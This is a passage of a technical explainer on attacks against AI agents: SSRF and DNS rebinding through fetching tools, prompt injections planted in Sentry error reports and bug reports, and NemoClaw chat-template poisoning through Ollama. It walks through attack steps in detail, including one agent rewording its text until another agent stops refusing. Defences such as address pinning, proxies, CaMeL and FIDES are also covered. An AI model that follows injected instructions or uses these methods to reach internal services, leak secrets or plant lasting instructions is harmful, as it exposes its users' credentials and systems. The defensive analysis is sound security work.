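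An agent misled by injected text still has legitimate access under all three methods, but developers can at least keep the token away from the model. If the agent can open the file that contains the token, injected text may lead the agent to reveal it. A hostile page in the victim's browser could then use the stolen token to call the server, if the browser and the server's header checks let the request through.

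## How an agent's fetching tool is turned on the local network

Many agents have a tool that downloads a web page and passes its text to the model. The tool sends its requests from the user's machine, or from a server inside a company's network, so it can reach addresses that an outsider cannot. An attacker who chooses the address can use the tool as a relay, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Developers often try to prevent this by having the tool refuse private addresses. DNS rebinding can get past this check if the tool looks up a name once to check it and again to connect. The attack doesn't require a web page to be open in the user's browser, so the browser's permission prompts do not stop it.

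### Two lookups in one tool call

Suppose a fetching tool runs on a developer's laptop, where another program shows its logs on port 8000 of the loopback address without asking for a password. The attacker owns `rebind.example` and runs its DNS server:

1. The model calls the fetching tool with the address `http://rebind.example:8000/logs`.
2. The tool looks up `rebind.example`. The attacker's DNS server returns 203.0.113.10, with a time-to-live of zero to discourage caching.
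3. The tool sees that 203.0.113.10 is a public address and accepts the URL.
4. The tool passes the URL to its HTTP client, the component that makes the connection. The URL still contains the name, so the client looks it up again and receives 127.0.0.1.
5. The client connects to port 8000 on the laptop and requests the logs.
6. The tool returns the logs to the model as if they were the text of a web page.

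Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because the tool checks one address and uses another.

The second DNS answer can also be the address of another machine on the local network. On a rented cloud server, it can be 169.254.169.254, the usual address of the metadata service, which gives programs on that server their access credentials. The older version of Amazon's service returns them in response to a plain GET request. The newer version requires a token that the caller must first get with a PUT request, which a simple fetching tool can't send.

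This attack needs less preparation than rebinding through a browser. The tool never connects to 203.0.113.10, so the attacker doesn't need a web server there, let alone one on the right port. Nobody has to keep a page open either, because both lookups happen within one tool call.

However, the reply goes to the model, not the attacker. To get the logs, the attacker must be the person chatting with the agent or get the agent to send the logs out in a later tool call. Many fetching tools send only GET requests, so they can read from a local service but can't make an MCP tool call, which has to be a POST.

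### The same result through a redirect

A redirect is a reply that tells the client to request a different address. The attacker puts an ordinary page on a public server, and the tool checks its address and connects. The server then replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:8000/logs
```

Many HTTP clients follow redirects automatically. If the tool checked only the first URL, its client follows the redirect and requests the logs from the laptop. The attacker doesn't need to control a DNS server or get the timing right.

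A redirect also gets past a Host allowlist, which stops rebinding. After rebinding, the tool's request has `rebind.example:8000` in its Host header, so the local server rejects it. After a redirect to 127.0.0.1, the Host header contains the server's real address and the request passes. It would normally pass an Origin check too, because a fetching tool that isn't a browser doesn't need to send an Origin header. A password on the local server stops both attacks.

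### How the address reaches the tool

Injected text can tell the agent to fetch the attacker's address, but the attack doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. The agent may follow an ordinary link while researching a topic, or a user may paste in a link and ask for a summary. In both cases the model does what the user wanted, and the URL looks like any other public address.

Sometimes the address comes from the chat client and doesn't pass through the model. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes such a case in version 1.0.0 of Laravel's AI kit, which developers use to build chat services. Clients could attach a file by giving its URL, and the server fetched it without any check. The server then passed the response to the model as an attachment, so internal data could appear in the model's answer.

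A malicious Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can supply addresses too. When an MCP client logs in to a remote server, it fetches several URLs that the server provides, and the MCP security guidance warns that these can point to internal machines. The guidance requires clients running on servers to consider this risk. It covers URLs used for login, but not those that a user or model gives to a fetching tool.

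### Two attacks under one name

"DNS rebinding" refers to both this attack and the one through a browser, and some surveys run them together. He and colleagues' count of MCP flaws, for example, gives both descriptions for the same flaw in the TypeScript kit. The two attacks need different fixes:

| | Through a browser | Through a fetching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks up the name twice | The user's browser | The agent's tool or its HTTP client |
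| Rule that the attack gets around | Same-origin policy | The tool's ban on private addresses |
| First recipient of the reply | The attacker's script | The model |
| Main fix | Host check or password on the local server | Connecting only to an address the tool has checked |

An attacker can also combine a browser attack with SSRF. In the Burp Suite flaw that Vulners lists as "DNS Rebinding SSRF", the rebinding happens only in the browser. The server's request tool then contacts other machines.

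The label "DNS rebinding" can also be wrong. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) describes a "DNS rebinding bypass" in mcp-searxng, an MCP server for web search. But the server only compared the host name, as text, with a list of forbidden names and addresses, so an attacker could use a name that always resolves to 127.0.0.1. Public services such as nip.io offer such names. Looking up the name once before the check would have caught this, but would not stop real rebinding.

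### CVE-2026-30858 in WeKnora

WeKnora is Tencent's open-source framework for searching documents and answering questions about them with a language model. Its agents have a tool called `web_fetch`. According to GCVE's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, the tool checked the URL and rejected private addresses, then passed the unchanged URL to a headless browser, which looked up the hostname again.

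The person who reported the flaw set up a DNS server that answered the first query with 1.1.1.1 and later ones with an address for the local machine. The first address belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, which shows that the attacker doesn't have to control that address. They then enabled web search on an agent and asked it to fetch a page from the test domain. The tool returned the content of a server on the machine that hosted WeKnora.

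The attack didn't work every time. The reporter notes that an attacker may have to reset the sequence of DNS answers and try again, probably because an extra lookup can use up the harmless answer. This matters little if the attacker can keep prompting the agent, but more if they have to wait for an agent to visit their page.

Using a real browser did not help, because `web_fetch` opens the address as the tab's main page, and Chromium's permission check does not cover pages opened this way.

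NVD's *CVE-2026-30858* (2026) lists all versions before 0.3.0 as vulnerable and 0.3.0 as the fixed version. The advisory gives the same version but doesn't describe the code change.

The records differ on how much access an attacker needs. The advisory's severity rating is based on an attacker with no prior access, while OSV's *CVE-2026-30858* (2026) bases its score of 6.5 out of 10 on an attacker with a low-privilege account. An attacker would usually need an account to prompt the agent directly, but not to plant a link for another person's agent to follow.

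WeKnora also had a redirect flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30247* (2026), its feature for importing a document from a URL checked the first address thoroughly but not the addresses it was redirected to. The feature also failed to block `host.docker.internal`, a name that a Docker container can use to reach the machine running it. Version 0.2.12 fixed these problems, but the `web_fetch` tool remained open to rebinding until 0.3.0.

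### An individual draft and its evidence

In June 2026 an independent researcher tried to draw general rules from such cases in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The paper cites three public issues about a fetching server in the MCP project's own repository and one about Playwright MCP. A browser tool such as Playwright MCP can be more dangerous than a plain fetching tool because it may have access to a profile where the user is logged in to other services.

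Syed notes that other people filed these four reports. They show that several people described the same pattern, but they don't prove that the maintainers accepted the findings, because anyone can open an issue.

The text is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Syed submitted it as an individual, and no IETF group has adopted it. It expires on 3 December 2026. Its claim that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements is too broad, since the specification requires servers to validate the Origin header.

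Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, sends a server three kinds of URL: a harmless external one, one that redirects to a forbidden address, and the metadata service's address. He tested it only on servers built for the purpose. None of the three uses a hostname whose DNS answer changes between lookups, so a server could pass the scan and still have the gap WeKnora had.

### The fixes reported in October 2026

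Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in The Next Web that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed SSRF flaws that Syed found. She gives his name as Syed Anas Mohiuddin.

Google has confirmed the flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and supplied the description in NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), which covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. A developer could use the toolbox to give an agent access to a chosen web service, with the model supplying part of the URL path. A crafted path could make that service reply with a redirect, which the toolbox followed without checking the destination. Stanciuc adds that Google's advisory credits Syed.

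The fix was already available by October. According to the security company IONIX, Google released it on 18 June in version 1.5.0, which checks destination addresses and protects against rebinding. The earlier Host check did not protect the toolbox's own outgoing requests.

Stanciuc relies on Syed's account of the JPMorgan finding. Syed says that a server for searching documentation had two fetching tools, one that accepted only approved domains and another that accepted any URL, and that the bank's disclosure team confirmed the finding and deployed a fix. He also says that Weaviate now restricts certain settings to Google's own hosts, and that five US federal MCP servers still have open findings. These claims are specific enough to be plausible, but they come from the person who made the reports and has an interest in their seeming important.

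Syed had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. They suggest that the mistake is easy to make, but they can't show how common it is, since he chose where to look. CloudSEK, a security vendor, cites a larger study in which BlueRock Security found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to SSRF. BlueRock also sells protection, and its figure doesn't separate servers that an attacker could reach in practice from those that merely accept any URL.

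### Closing the gap

A fetching tool can close the gap by making sure that the address it checks is the one it connects to:

1. **Restrict the URL.** The tool accepts only `http` and `https` URLs and reads them with a standard library.
2. **Resolve once.** It looks up the name and keeps all the addresses returned, both IPv4 and IPv6.
3. **Test every address.** It refuses the request if any of them is not public. If it tested only the first, an attacker could return a public address and 127.0.0.1 together, as in the faster variant of the browser attack.
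4. **Connect to a tested address.** The client connects without another lookup, which is called pinning. It still uses the original name in the Host header and when it checks the HTTPS certificate.
5. **Repeat for each redirect.** The tool turns off automatic redirects and treats each new address as a new URL, starting from step 1.

Laravel's fix follows this pattern. Barnes reports that version 1.0.1 of the AI kit tests every redirect and pins the connection to the addresses it has tested. A tool can get the same result by running the test inside the HTTP client at the moment of connection. Syed's draft requires a check at this point.

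Leaving out a step has predictable results, if the client follows redirects automatically:

| What the tool does | Name that always resolves to 127.0.0.1 | Name whose answer changes | Redirect to 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the name as text | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| Resolves and checks, then connects by name | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Connects to the checked address | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through |
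| Does the same for every redirect | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Some developers know about the gap and leave it open. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* (2026) reports that the developers of ContextForge, a gateway for MCP servers, acknowledged the gap in two places in its source code. ContextForge's flaw is harder to exploit than WeKnora's because an attacker needs high privileges to use the affected function.

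### Where the checks fail

The address test is easy to get wrong because the same destination can be written in several ways. In a test documented by DevGuard, mcp-searxng's hardened mode still returned text from a service on 127.0.0.1. It didn't treat 0.0.0.0 as internal, and it missed IPv4 addresses embedded in IPv6 ones, such as `::ffff:127.0.0.1`. The tester ran the server over stdio, which doesn't limit where the server can connect. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes a similar mistake in how auth-fetch-mcp handles embedded addresses.

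ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers in containers, missed another kind of embedded address, which some networks use to connect IPv6 machines to IPv4 ones. OffSeq's *GHSA-pph6-vfjv-vpjw* notes that an attacker could use this mainly to find out which internal machines respond, without seeing the responses.

The MCP guidance therefore advises developers not to write address validation themselves. Accepting only addresses known to be public is also safer than listing all the forbidden ones. Even dedicated checks can be flawed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a flaw in the two mcp-fetch-server functions that validate the URL and the resolved address, and rates its severity 9.2 out of 10.

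Pinning is difficult if the tool uses a headless browser, which does its own DNS lookups and opens further connections for images and scripts. Pinning only the first address doesn't cover those further connections. According to a 7 October entry in GCVE's *CWE-918*, the rebinding and redirect flaw in PraisonAI, an agent framework, also affected its Chromium-based crawler.

### Enforcing the rule outside the tool

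An outbound proxy can apply the same rule to every request, including those from a headless browser. The tool sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy resolves it, checks the addresses and connects. Each redirect goes through the proxy as a new request. The MCP guidance suggests Smokescreen, a proxy designed to block SSRF.

The proxy helps only if the tool cannot bypass it. Developers often select a proxy with an environment variable, which a program can ignore, and many setups exempt `localhost`. A firewall rule should block all other outgoing connections from the tool. If the proxy runs on the user's machine, it must also reliably refuse loopback addresses. A proxy there defeats Chromium's permission check, which relies on the proxy's address.

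A separate network namespace, a Linux feature that containers use, gives the tool its own loopback address. A request to 127.0.0.1 reaches only programs in the same namespace, whatever DNS answer or redirect produced that address. The office network and the metadata service may still be reachable, so the firewall has to block them. A name such as `host.docker.internal` can also resolve to the user's machine.

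Isolation also does not restrict code that runs outside the container. ToolHive ran MCP servers in containers, but it fetched their login information with requests made from the host machine, according to OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54*. Before version 0.31.0, a malicious remote server could supply an internal URL, which ToolHive would then fetch from the host. ToolHive already had code to block private addresses but did not use it for these requests.

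### When the agent needs a local address

Some legitimate tasks require access that these defences block. A developer may ask an agent to test a website running at `http://localhost:3000`, which a strict tool will not fetch. Google's toolbox has an `allowPrivateNetworks` setting for such cases, and mcp-searxng has a similar one. A developer who turns on such a setting to test one website may also expose the log viewer on port 8000, the router's settings page and any tool server that doesn't require a password.

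A narrower exception would permit only port 3000 on 127.0.0.1, and only for the current task. A list of permitted IP ranges can't limit access this way, because all services on 127.0.0.1 share the same IP address. The user or the host application should set the exception, since a model that can grant it may follow a web page's instructions to do so. Even then, injected text could send the agent to the test website, which may have an administration page or a copy of real customer data.

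The developer can instead put the test website and the agent's browser in one network namespace, with no other services. The browser can then open `localhost:3000` without having access to the rest of the machine. This becomes harder when the website needs a database or another internal service, since the agent can reach each service added to the namespace. If the agent also has a tool that runs commands on the developer's own machine, it can use that tool to fetch any local address, regardless of the restrictions on its fetching tool.

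## How injected instructions become tool calls and repeat themselves

A fetching tool only lets an attacker request addresses, but injected text can make the model use any tool the agent has, including those that run commands, edit files and send messages. The attacker doesn't need to know a tool server's port or password, because the agent already has a working connection to it.

The model doesn't follow injected instructions every time, but agents read a lot of text, and one successful injection can leave behind text that the agent reads again later. In an injection loop, injected text causes a tool call whose result or stored effect brings attacker-controlled text back into the agent's context.

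### From a bug report to a command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the newest bug in a project. An attacker filed the bug report and included instructions that look like advice on fixing the fault. The attack would go as follows:

1. The host application adds the developer's request to the model's context, which also contains the list of tools.
2. The model issues a tool call to fetch the report. The server returns the text, and the host adds it to the context.
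3. The model produces its next output from the whole context. If it treats the attacker's advice as part of the job, it issues a call to run the recommended command.
4. The host sends the call to the server that offers the command tool, which runs the command with the developer's privileges.
5. The command's output enters the context. The command may also change a file, or the agent may save a note about the fix for next time.
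6. On a later turn or in a new session, the agent reads that output, file or note. If it contains the attacker's text, the cycle continues from step 3.

The host labels each message in the context with a role, such as "user", "tool" or "system" (the application's standing instructions). But the model receives the messages as one continuous text, with markers between them. Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others, which makes the wrong call in step 3 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

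An attacker can phrase the injected instruction as advice. Genuine bug reports often recommend running a command, and an agent that ignored all such advice would be less useful to the developer.

### A valid request from the right client

If the command tool is an MCP server on 127.0.0.1:8000, the request in step 4 has these headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8000
Authorization: Bearer 9f86d081884c7d659a2feaa0c55ad015
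Mcp-Name: run_command
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
```

An injected command has the same headers as one the developer wanted. The Host header contains the server's real address, and the Origin header is missing because the client is not a browser. The token is correct because the client attaches it to every call. The server could detect the attack only from the command itself, and it has no copy of the conversation to compare it with.

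This also makes an injection hard to investigate. The server's logs show an ordinary call from a known client, whereas DNS rebinding may leave a foreign name in the Host or Origin header. To find the cause, an investigator needs the host's record of what the model had read.

### Invented errors in Sentry

Tool output can carry injected text even when it comes from a reputable service. Sentry collects error reports from running websites and apps, and developers can connect it to a coding agent through an MCP server. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, describes an attack that starts with an invented report. Tenet calls it "agentjacking":

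1. The attacker copies the target's DSN, a credential that lets a website send errors to Sentry. It appears in the site's public code, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish because it can't be used to read anything.
2. The attacker uses the DSN to send an invented error. Part of it imitates Sentry's own advice on resolving errors and recommends running a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code.
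3. A developer asks an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to investigate unresolved errors.
4. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the attacker's text with the rest.
5. The agent runs the package with the developer's privileges. The package can then collect passwords and keys and send them to the attacker.

Sentry's MCP server retrieves errors but doesn't run commands. The agent ran the commands with its own command-line tool. A developer who reviewed the two tools separately might find both acceptable, because the danger comes from giving them to the same agent.

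Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry accounts accept invented errors. This figure doesn't show how many of them let an agent read the errors and run commands. Tenet's controlled tests, in which more than 100 agents acted on injected errors, provide stronger evidence.

According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet says it told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and that Sentry then added a filter for the text used in the tests. Such a filter stops exact copies, but an attacker can reword the text. Tenet concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the running agent, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells security for agents. Developers can also avoid giving the command-line tool to any agent that reads outside reports.

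The June attack went through the cycle only once, ending when the agent ran the command. Tenet came closer to a loop in August with a follow-up called "Ghostjacking". SecurityWeek reports that Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a crafted error and adopted the fake fix as its own. Seer's fix then reached a coding agent that trusted Seer, and the coding agent ran the attacker's code.

The attacker's text therefore passed from Seer's output into the coding agent's context. It also gained credibility, because the coding agent received it as a diagnosis from Sentry's product and not as part of a stranger's error report. The text did not return to Seer, so the two agents did not form a closed loop.

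### How often agents follow injected text

Tenet's Sentry attack had an 85% success rate across more than 100 targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, which doesn't give the exact number of attempts. Agents ran the code even when they were instructed to ignore untrusted data.

In August Tenet tested an attack involving Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic. It succeeded against Claude Code in 9 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

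Tenet designed these attacks to succeed and published the ones that did. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower success rate from an independent benchmark with a wider range of attacks. Attacks on open-source web-browsing agents succeeded 32.55% of the time. Commercial agents did better but were still vulnerable.

That figure combines three kinds of attack: instructions injected into web pages, pages with deceptive designs, and harmful requests from the user. It is therefore not a rate for indirect prompt injection alone. In the third kind, the user is the attacker, so no outsider has to mislead the agent.

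The benchmark corrects for the common mistake of counting a failed attack as a successful defence when the agent simply couldn't operate the page. Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task that required the same steps, and counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could complete the harmless task.

They also tested the same models in different harnesses, the software around a model that shows it web pages and carries out its decisions. The model, the harness and the particular combination of the two each had a statistically significant effect on security. A low rate for a model in one product therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

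A harness may also fail to apply a safeguard that the operator turned on. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Meged used the settings Google recommends for handling untrusted input, but Gemini CLI did not enforce one of the configured restrictions when it ran a command. Google's advisory lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

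Wu and colleagues included only attack methods that at least two earlier studies had confirmed. This makes the tests easier to reproduce, but developers may already have trained their models against these methods. New wording could work better, so the benchmark may underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. It may also overestimate the success rate of crude text scattered across the web.

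### What repetition does to a small rate

Even a low success rate can produce a high total risk if the agent reads attacker-controlled text often. Let *p* be the probability that the agent follows the text in one reading. The probability that it does not is 1 − *p*. If the readings are independent, the probability that it resists all *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one success for the attacker is therefore:

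1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an injection succeeds in 1% of readings, the probability that the agent resists it 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th reading.

| Success rate per reading | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
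| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |

If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about ten times as many readings for the same chance of success. This is a real improvement, but automated agents can read a thousand pages without anyone noticing.

The number *n* counts only readings of hostile text. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day and one page in 1,000 is hostile. It will read about 37 hostile pages in a year, and if each reading has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 31%. If the attacker instead targets 1,000 agents and each reads the same hostile page once, at least one will almost certainly follow its instructions.

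Real readings are not independent, because a model often responds the same way to the same text in the same setting. Suppose a measured success rate of 1% is an average over many users, and the attack always works on 1% of their setups and never on the others. Showing the text to one randomly chosen user's agent 100 times then gives the attacker a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independent readings would give.

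A less extreme case gives a result in between. If the attack never works on half the setups and works 2% of the time on the other half, the average rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success over 100 readings is about 43%. When the rate varies between setups but stays fixed within each one, the formula gives an upper limit on that chance for a randomly chosen setup.

An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit, because the rate rises from one attempt to the next. SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which Tenet used one AI agent to attack another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking agent changed its text until the target ran the attack. The two agents ran in separate sessions with memory off, so neither had information about the other.

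Meged reported several flaws in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on software projects, and Anthropic fixed each one. According to Help Net Security, he similarly learned from each patch where to look next. In the last round he still obtained secrets, without making the agent contact an outside server or write to a file.

### Where the text stays between readings

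An attacker normally has to get the agent to read hostile text again for each new attempt. But if the first successful injection saves the text somewhere the agent regularly reads, the agent will reread it without further action by the attacker.

| Where the text is | How it returns to the context | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The host includes earlier messages in each new turn | Starting a new conversation |
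| Project file | The agent opens the file during a later task | Restoring a clean copy |
| Agent's memory or settings | The host loads them in later sessions | Deleting the entry |
| Model's chat template | The model server applies it to every request | Restoring the original template |

A new conversation clears only the first of these. Files can also carry text between agents. Help Net Security reports that this can happen with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, when several stages of a workflow share a folder. Each stage treats what the previous one wrote as trusted context, so if injected text can influence the first stage's output, the second may follow it without reading the original source.

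Public discussion threads can have the same effect. In Meged's attack on automated coding agents, the agent read a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that contained a fake bug report. It took commands from the report, ran them after an automatic approval and posted the output in the same thread, which leaked secrets. If the agent read the thread again on a later run, the posted output would enter its context, but the article doesn't describe this happening.

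The evidence for persistence through memory is less detailed. Infosecurity Magazine reports Tenet's claim that an attacker can leave backdoors in an agent's memory, settings and tools. This is plausible, since agents can often write to all three. But a convincing test would have to show that the agent saved the injected text, loaded it in a new session and followed it, and report a success rate for each step.

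### NemoClaw: DNS rebinding changes the model's template

NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox that restricts its access to the user's files, network and other programs. NVIDIA released it in March 2026 as a safer way to run such agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). Users can run the model on their own machine with Ollama, which NemoClaw sets up.

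This setup let a web page add lasting instructions to the model. Itach and Luz demonstrated the attack on 25 August (*Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, 2026), and the flaw is listed as CVE-2026-65105.

The problem began when NemoClaw made Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0, which opened port 11434 on all of the machine's network interfaces. NemoClaw did this because its sandbox runs in a Docker container, which can't reach the host's 127.0.0.1, where Ollama normally listens. The installer still told users that Ollama was on `localhost:11434`, so they had little reason to suspect that the port was open to the network.

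Ollama requires no password and relies on two header checks. It skips the Host check when it listens on an address other than loopback, much as the TypeScript and Python MCP kits do by default. Only the Origin check remained, and it accepts any request whose Origin and Host headers match, as they do after DNS rebinding. The attack went as follows:

1. The user visits the attacker's page on port 11434.
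2. The attacker's DNS server changes the address for the page's domain to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's script requests a list of the installed models from its own site, and the request reaches Ollama.
4. The script fetches the chosen model's chat template through `/api/show`.
5. It adds an instruction to the template and saves the result under the model's existing name through `/api/create`.
6. When OpenClaw next uses the model, Ollama applies the altered template.

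A Host allowlist would have blocked the script's requests to Ollama. Ollama had added its Host check after Doussot reported a rebinding flaw in 2024, but the address NemoClaw chose disabled that check.

### How the altered template works

OpenClaw sends Ollama a list of messages, each labelled with its role. Ollama uses the chat template to turn the list into the single text that the model receives. The template adds the markers between messages and describes the available tools.

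Itach and Luz first considered the simpler method of changing the system prompt stored with the model. This works when a person uses Ollama directly. But OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one, so the agent would never have received the attacker's instruction.

Ollama applies the template later, after it has received OpenClaw's messages. The altered version kept all the original formatting and added the attacker's instruction to the end of every system message:

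| | System message that OpenClaw sends | System message that the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | OpenClaw's instructions | OpenClaw's instructions |
| Altered template | OpenClaw's instructions | OpenClaw's instructions, then the attacker's |

The instruction thus appears in the role that models usually give the most weight. As in the attack on Cline's Kanban server, nothing in the model's input shows that the instruction came from a web page. The instruction also affects every other program that uses the same model on that machine, and it persists when the user starts a new conversation.

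Changing the template doesn't alter the model's name or size, and OpenClaw doesn't see the template when it sends a message. But anyone with access to Ollama can read the template through `/api/show`, as the attacker's script did, and compare it with the publisher's original. Luz therefore overstated how well the change is hidden when telling SiliconANGLE that it sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see".

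In the demonstration, the researchers sent the agent the same prompt before and after the visit to the hostile page. The altered template contained an instruction to include a marker. The marker appeared in the second answer, which shows that the model received and followed the instruction.

Itach and Luz say the same method could make the agent write insecure code, hide security warnings or send conversations to the attacker. The demonstration did not include these uses, and a model that adds a harmless marker might refuse some of them. The sandbox would reduce the damage to the user's own machine, but not to company systems that the agent has permission to use.

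Itach and Luz's page used plain HTTP, so a browser that enforces the Local Network Access draft should refuse its requests to 127.0.0.1. They don't say which browser they used. Other devices on the same network could connect to Ollama without going through a browser.

### Which NemoClaw versions are affected

NVIDIA released a patch on the day Itach and Luz published their findings. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that NVIDIA's bulletin lists NemoClaw for Linux as affected in all versions up to and including 0.0.25.

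Security records also list version 0.0.18 as fixed, but for a different flaw, *CVE-2026-24222*, in which injected text could make the agent read environment variables from the user's machine and send them to an attacker. Versions 0.0.18 to 0.0.25 contain that fix but are still vulnerable to the template attack.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that, on "covered topologies", NemoClaw now rejects an Ollama server that listens beyond the loopback address. The rule may not apply to some network layouts. Users can check which address Ollama listens on instead of relying only on NemoClaw's version number.

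The official record describes less damage than the researchers demonstrated. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), the record mentions information disclosure and denial of service, but not changes to the model. It rates the effect on integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data, as "none".

The record may describe a different route to the same server. Its score is based on an attacker on a neighbouring network and no action by the user, which fits another device connecting directly to Ollama but not a web page that the user has to open. However, that device could also use `/api/create` to change the template, so the integrity rating is hard to justify on either route. With integrity rated "high", the standard formula would give a severity of 8.8 instead of NVIDIA's 8.1.

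The omission matters because Ollama stores the template with the model, so a new version of NemoClaw can close the network access without repairing a template that an attacker has already changed. Anyone who ran an affected version should check the template, or delete the model and download it again.

### Loops that remain conjectural

In the NemoClaw attack, a script in the user's browser stored the instruction, so the agent did not have to follow any injected text for it to be stored. The instruction then returned with every request. It would become part of an injection loop if it made the agent store attacker-controlled text again.

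The sandboxed agent might be able to do this without a browser, because it needs a connection to Ollama to use the model. If the sandbox also lets it call `/api/create`, text on an ordinary web page could cause the agent to change its own model's template. A Host check would not stop the request, because it would not come from a browser. Itach and Luz do not report testing this.

Another possible loop combines NemoClaw with AutoJack, in which an agent opened a hostile page whose script then reached a local service. An attacker could alter the template to make the agent visit such a page regularly. If the user repaired the template but had not yet closed the network access, the page could alter it again. Researchers have demonstrated the two attacks on different products, but the combination would work only if the agent's browser could reach Ollama.

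A loop could also spread between agents, for example if injected text made each agent post a copy in a public discussion that others read. If agents read each copy *r* times before someone deletes it, and each reading has a probability *p* of producing one new copy, then each copy produces *r* × *p* new ones on average. The text tends to die out unless this number is above one.

If each reading had a 1% chance of producing a new copy, agents would have to read each copy more than 100 times on average for the text to keep spreading. An entry in one agent's memory might take months to reach that number, while a comment in a busy software project might take a day. If the project's maintainers deleted each copy after 20 readings, each would produce only 0.2 new copies on average, and the text would soon disappear.

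## Binding tool calls to what the user asked for

A tool server cannot distinguish an injected call from one the user wanted, so the host application has to compare each call with the user's request. With intent binding, the host allows a tool call only if it can trace the call to that request.

### One task and one hostile page

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarise this page and save it to my notes." The agent has tools named `fetch_page`, `read_file`, `save_note` and `send_email`. The page is an ordinary article, except that an attacker has added text asking the agent to email a private file to an outside address. An agent with no defence might make four calls:

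1. It fetches the page.
2. It opens the private file.
3. It emails the file to the attacker.
4. It saves a summary of the page.

The user gets the note they wanted and may never notice the other two calls. A useful defence has to stop call 3, and preferably call 2, while letting call 4 through. Call 4 is the difficult one because the agent makes it after reading the attacker's text.

### CaMeL: settling the plan before reading the page

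CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, derives the plan from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. For this task, the plan would look roughly like this:

```text
page    = fetch_page("https://news.example/report")
summary = summarise(page)
save_note(summary)
```

The plan fixes which calls the agent makes, in what order, and which values go into each. The attacker's text arrives as the value of `page` after the plan is fixed, so it can't add a step. No step in the plan opens a private file or sends an email, so the agent never makes calls 2 and 3.

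A language model still has to read the page to summarise it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. A second, quarantined model reads the page but has no tools. The attacker may get this model to write a false summary, but the plan determines where that summary goes.

Some plans need an untrusted value as an argument. If the user had asked the agent to email the summary to the article's author, the address would have to come from the page, and the attacker could put their own address there. The agent would then follow the plan the user wanted but send the email to the attacker. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, so that a rule can block the use of an email address taken from a web page.

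According to *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal architecture and affects how well the agent completes tasks. Planning in advance also works poorly for some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks".

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts what it can do with untrusted data. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

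The label on data made from several sources combines the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

Ordinary program code, which injected text can't persuade, then checks each tool call against rules such as these:

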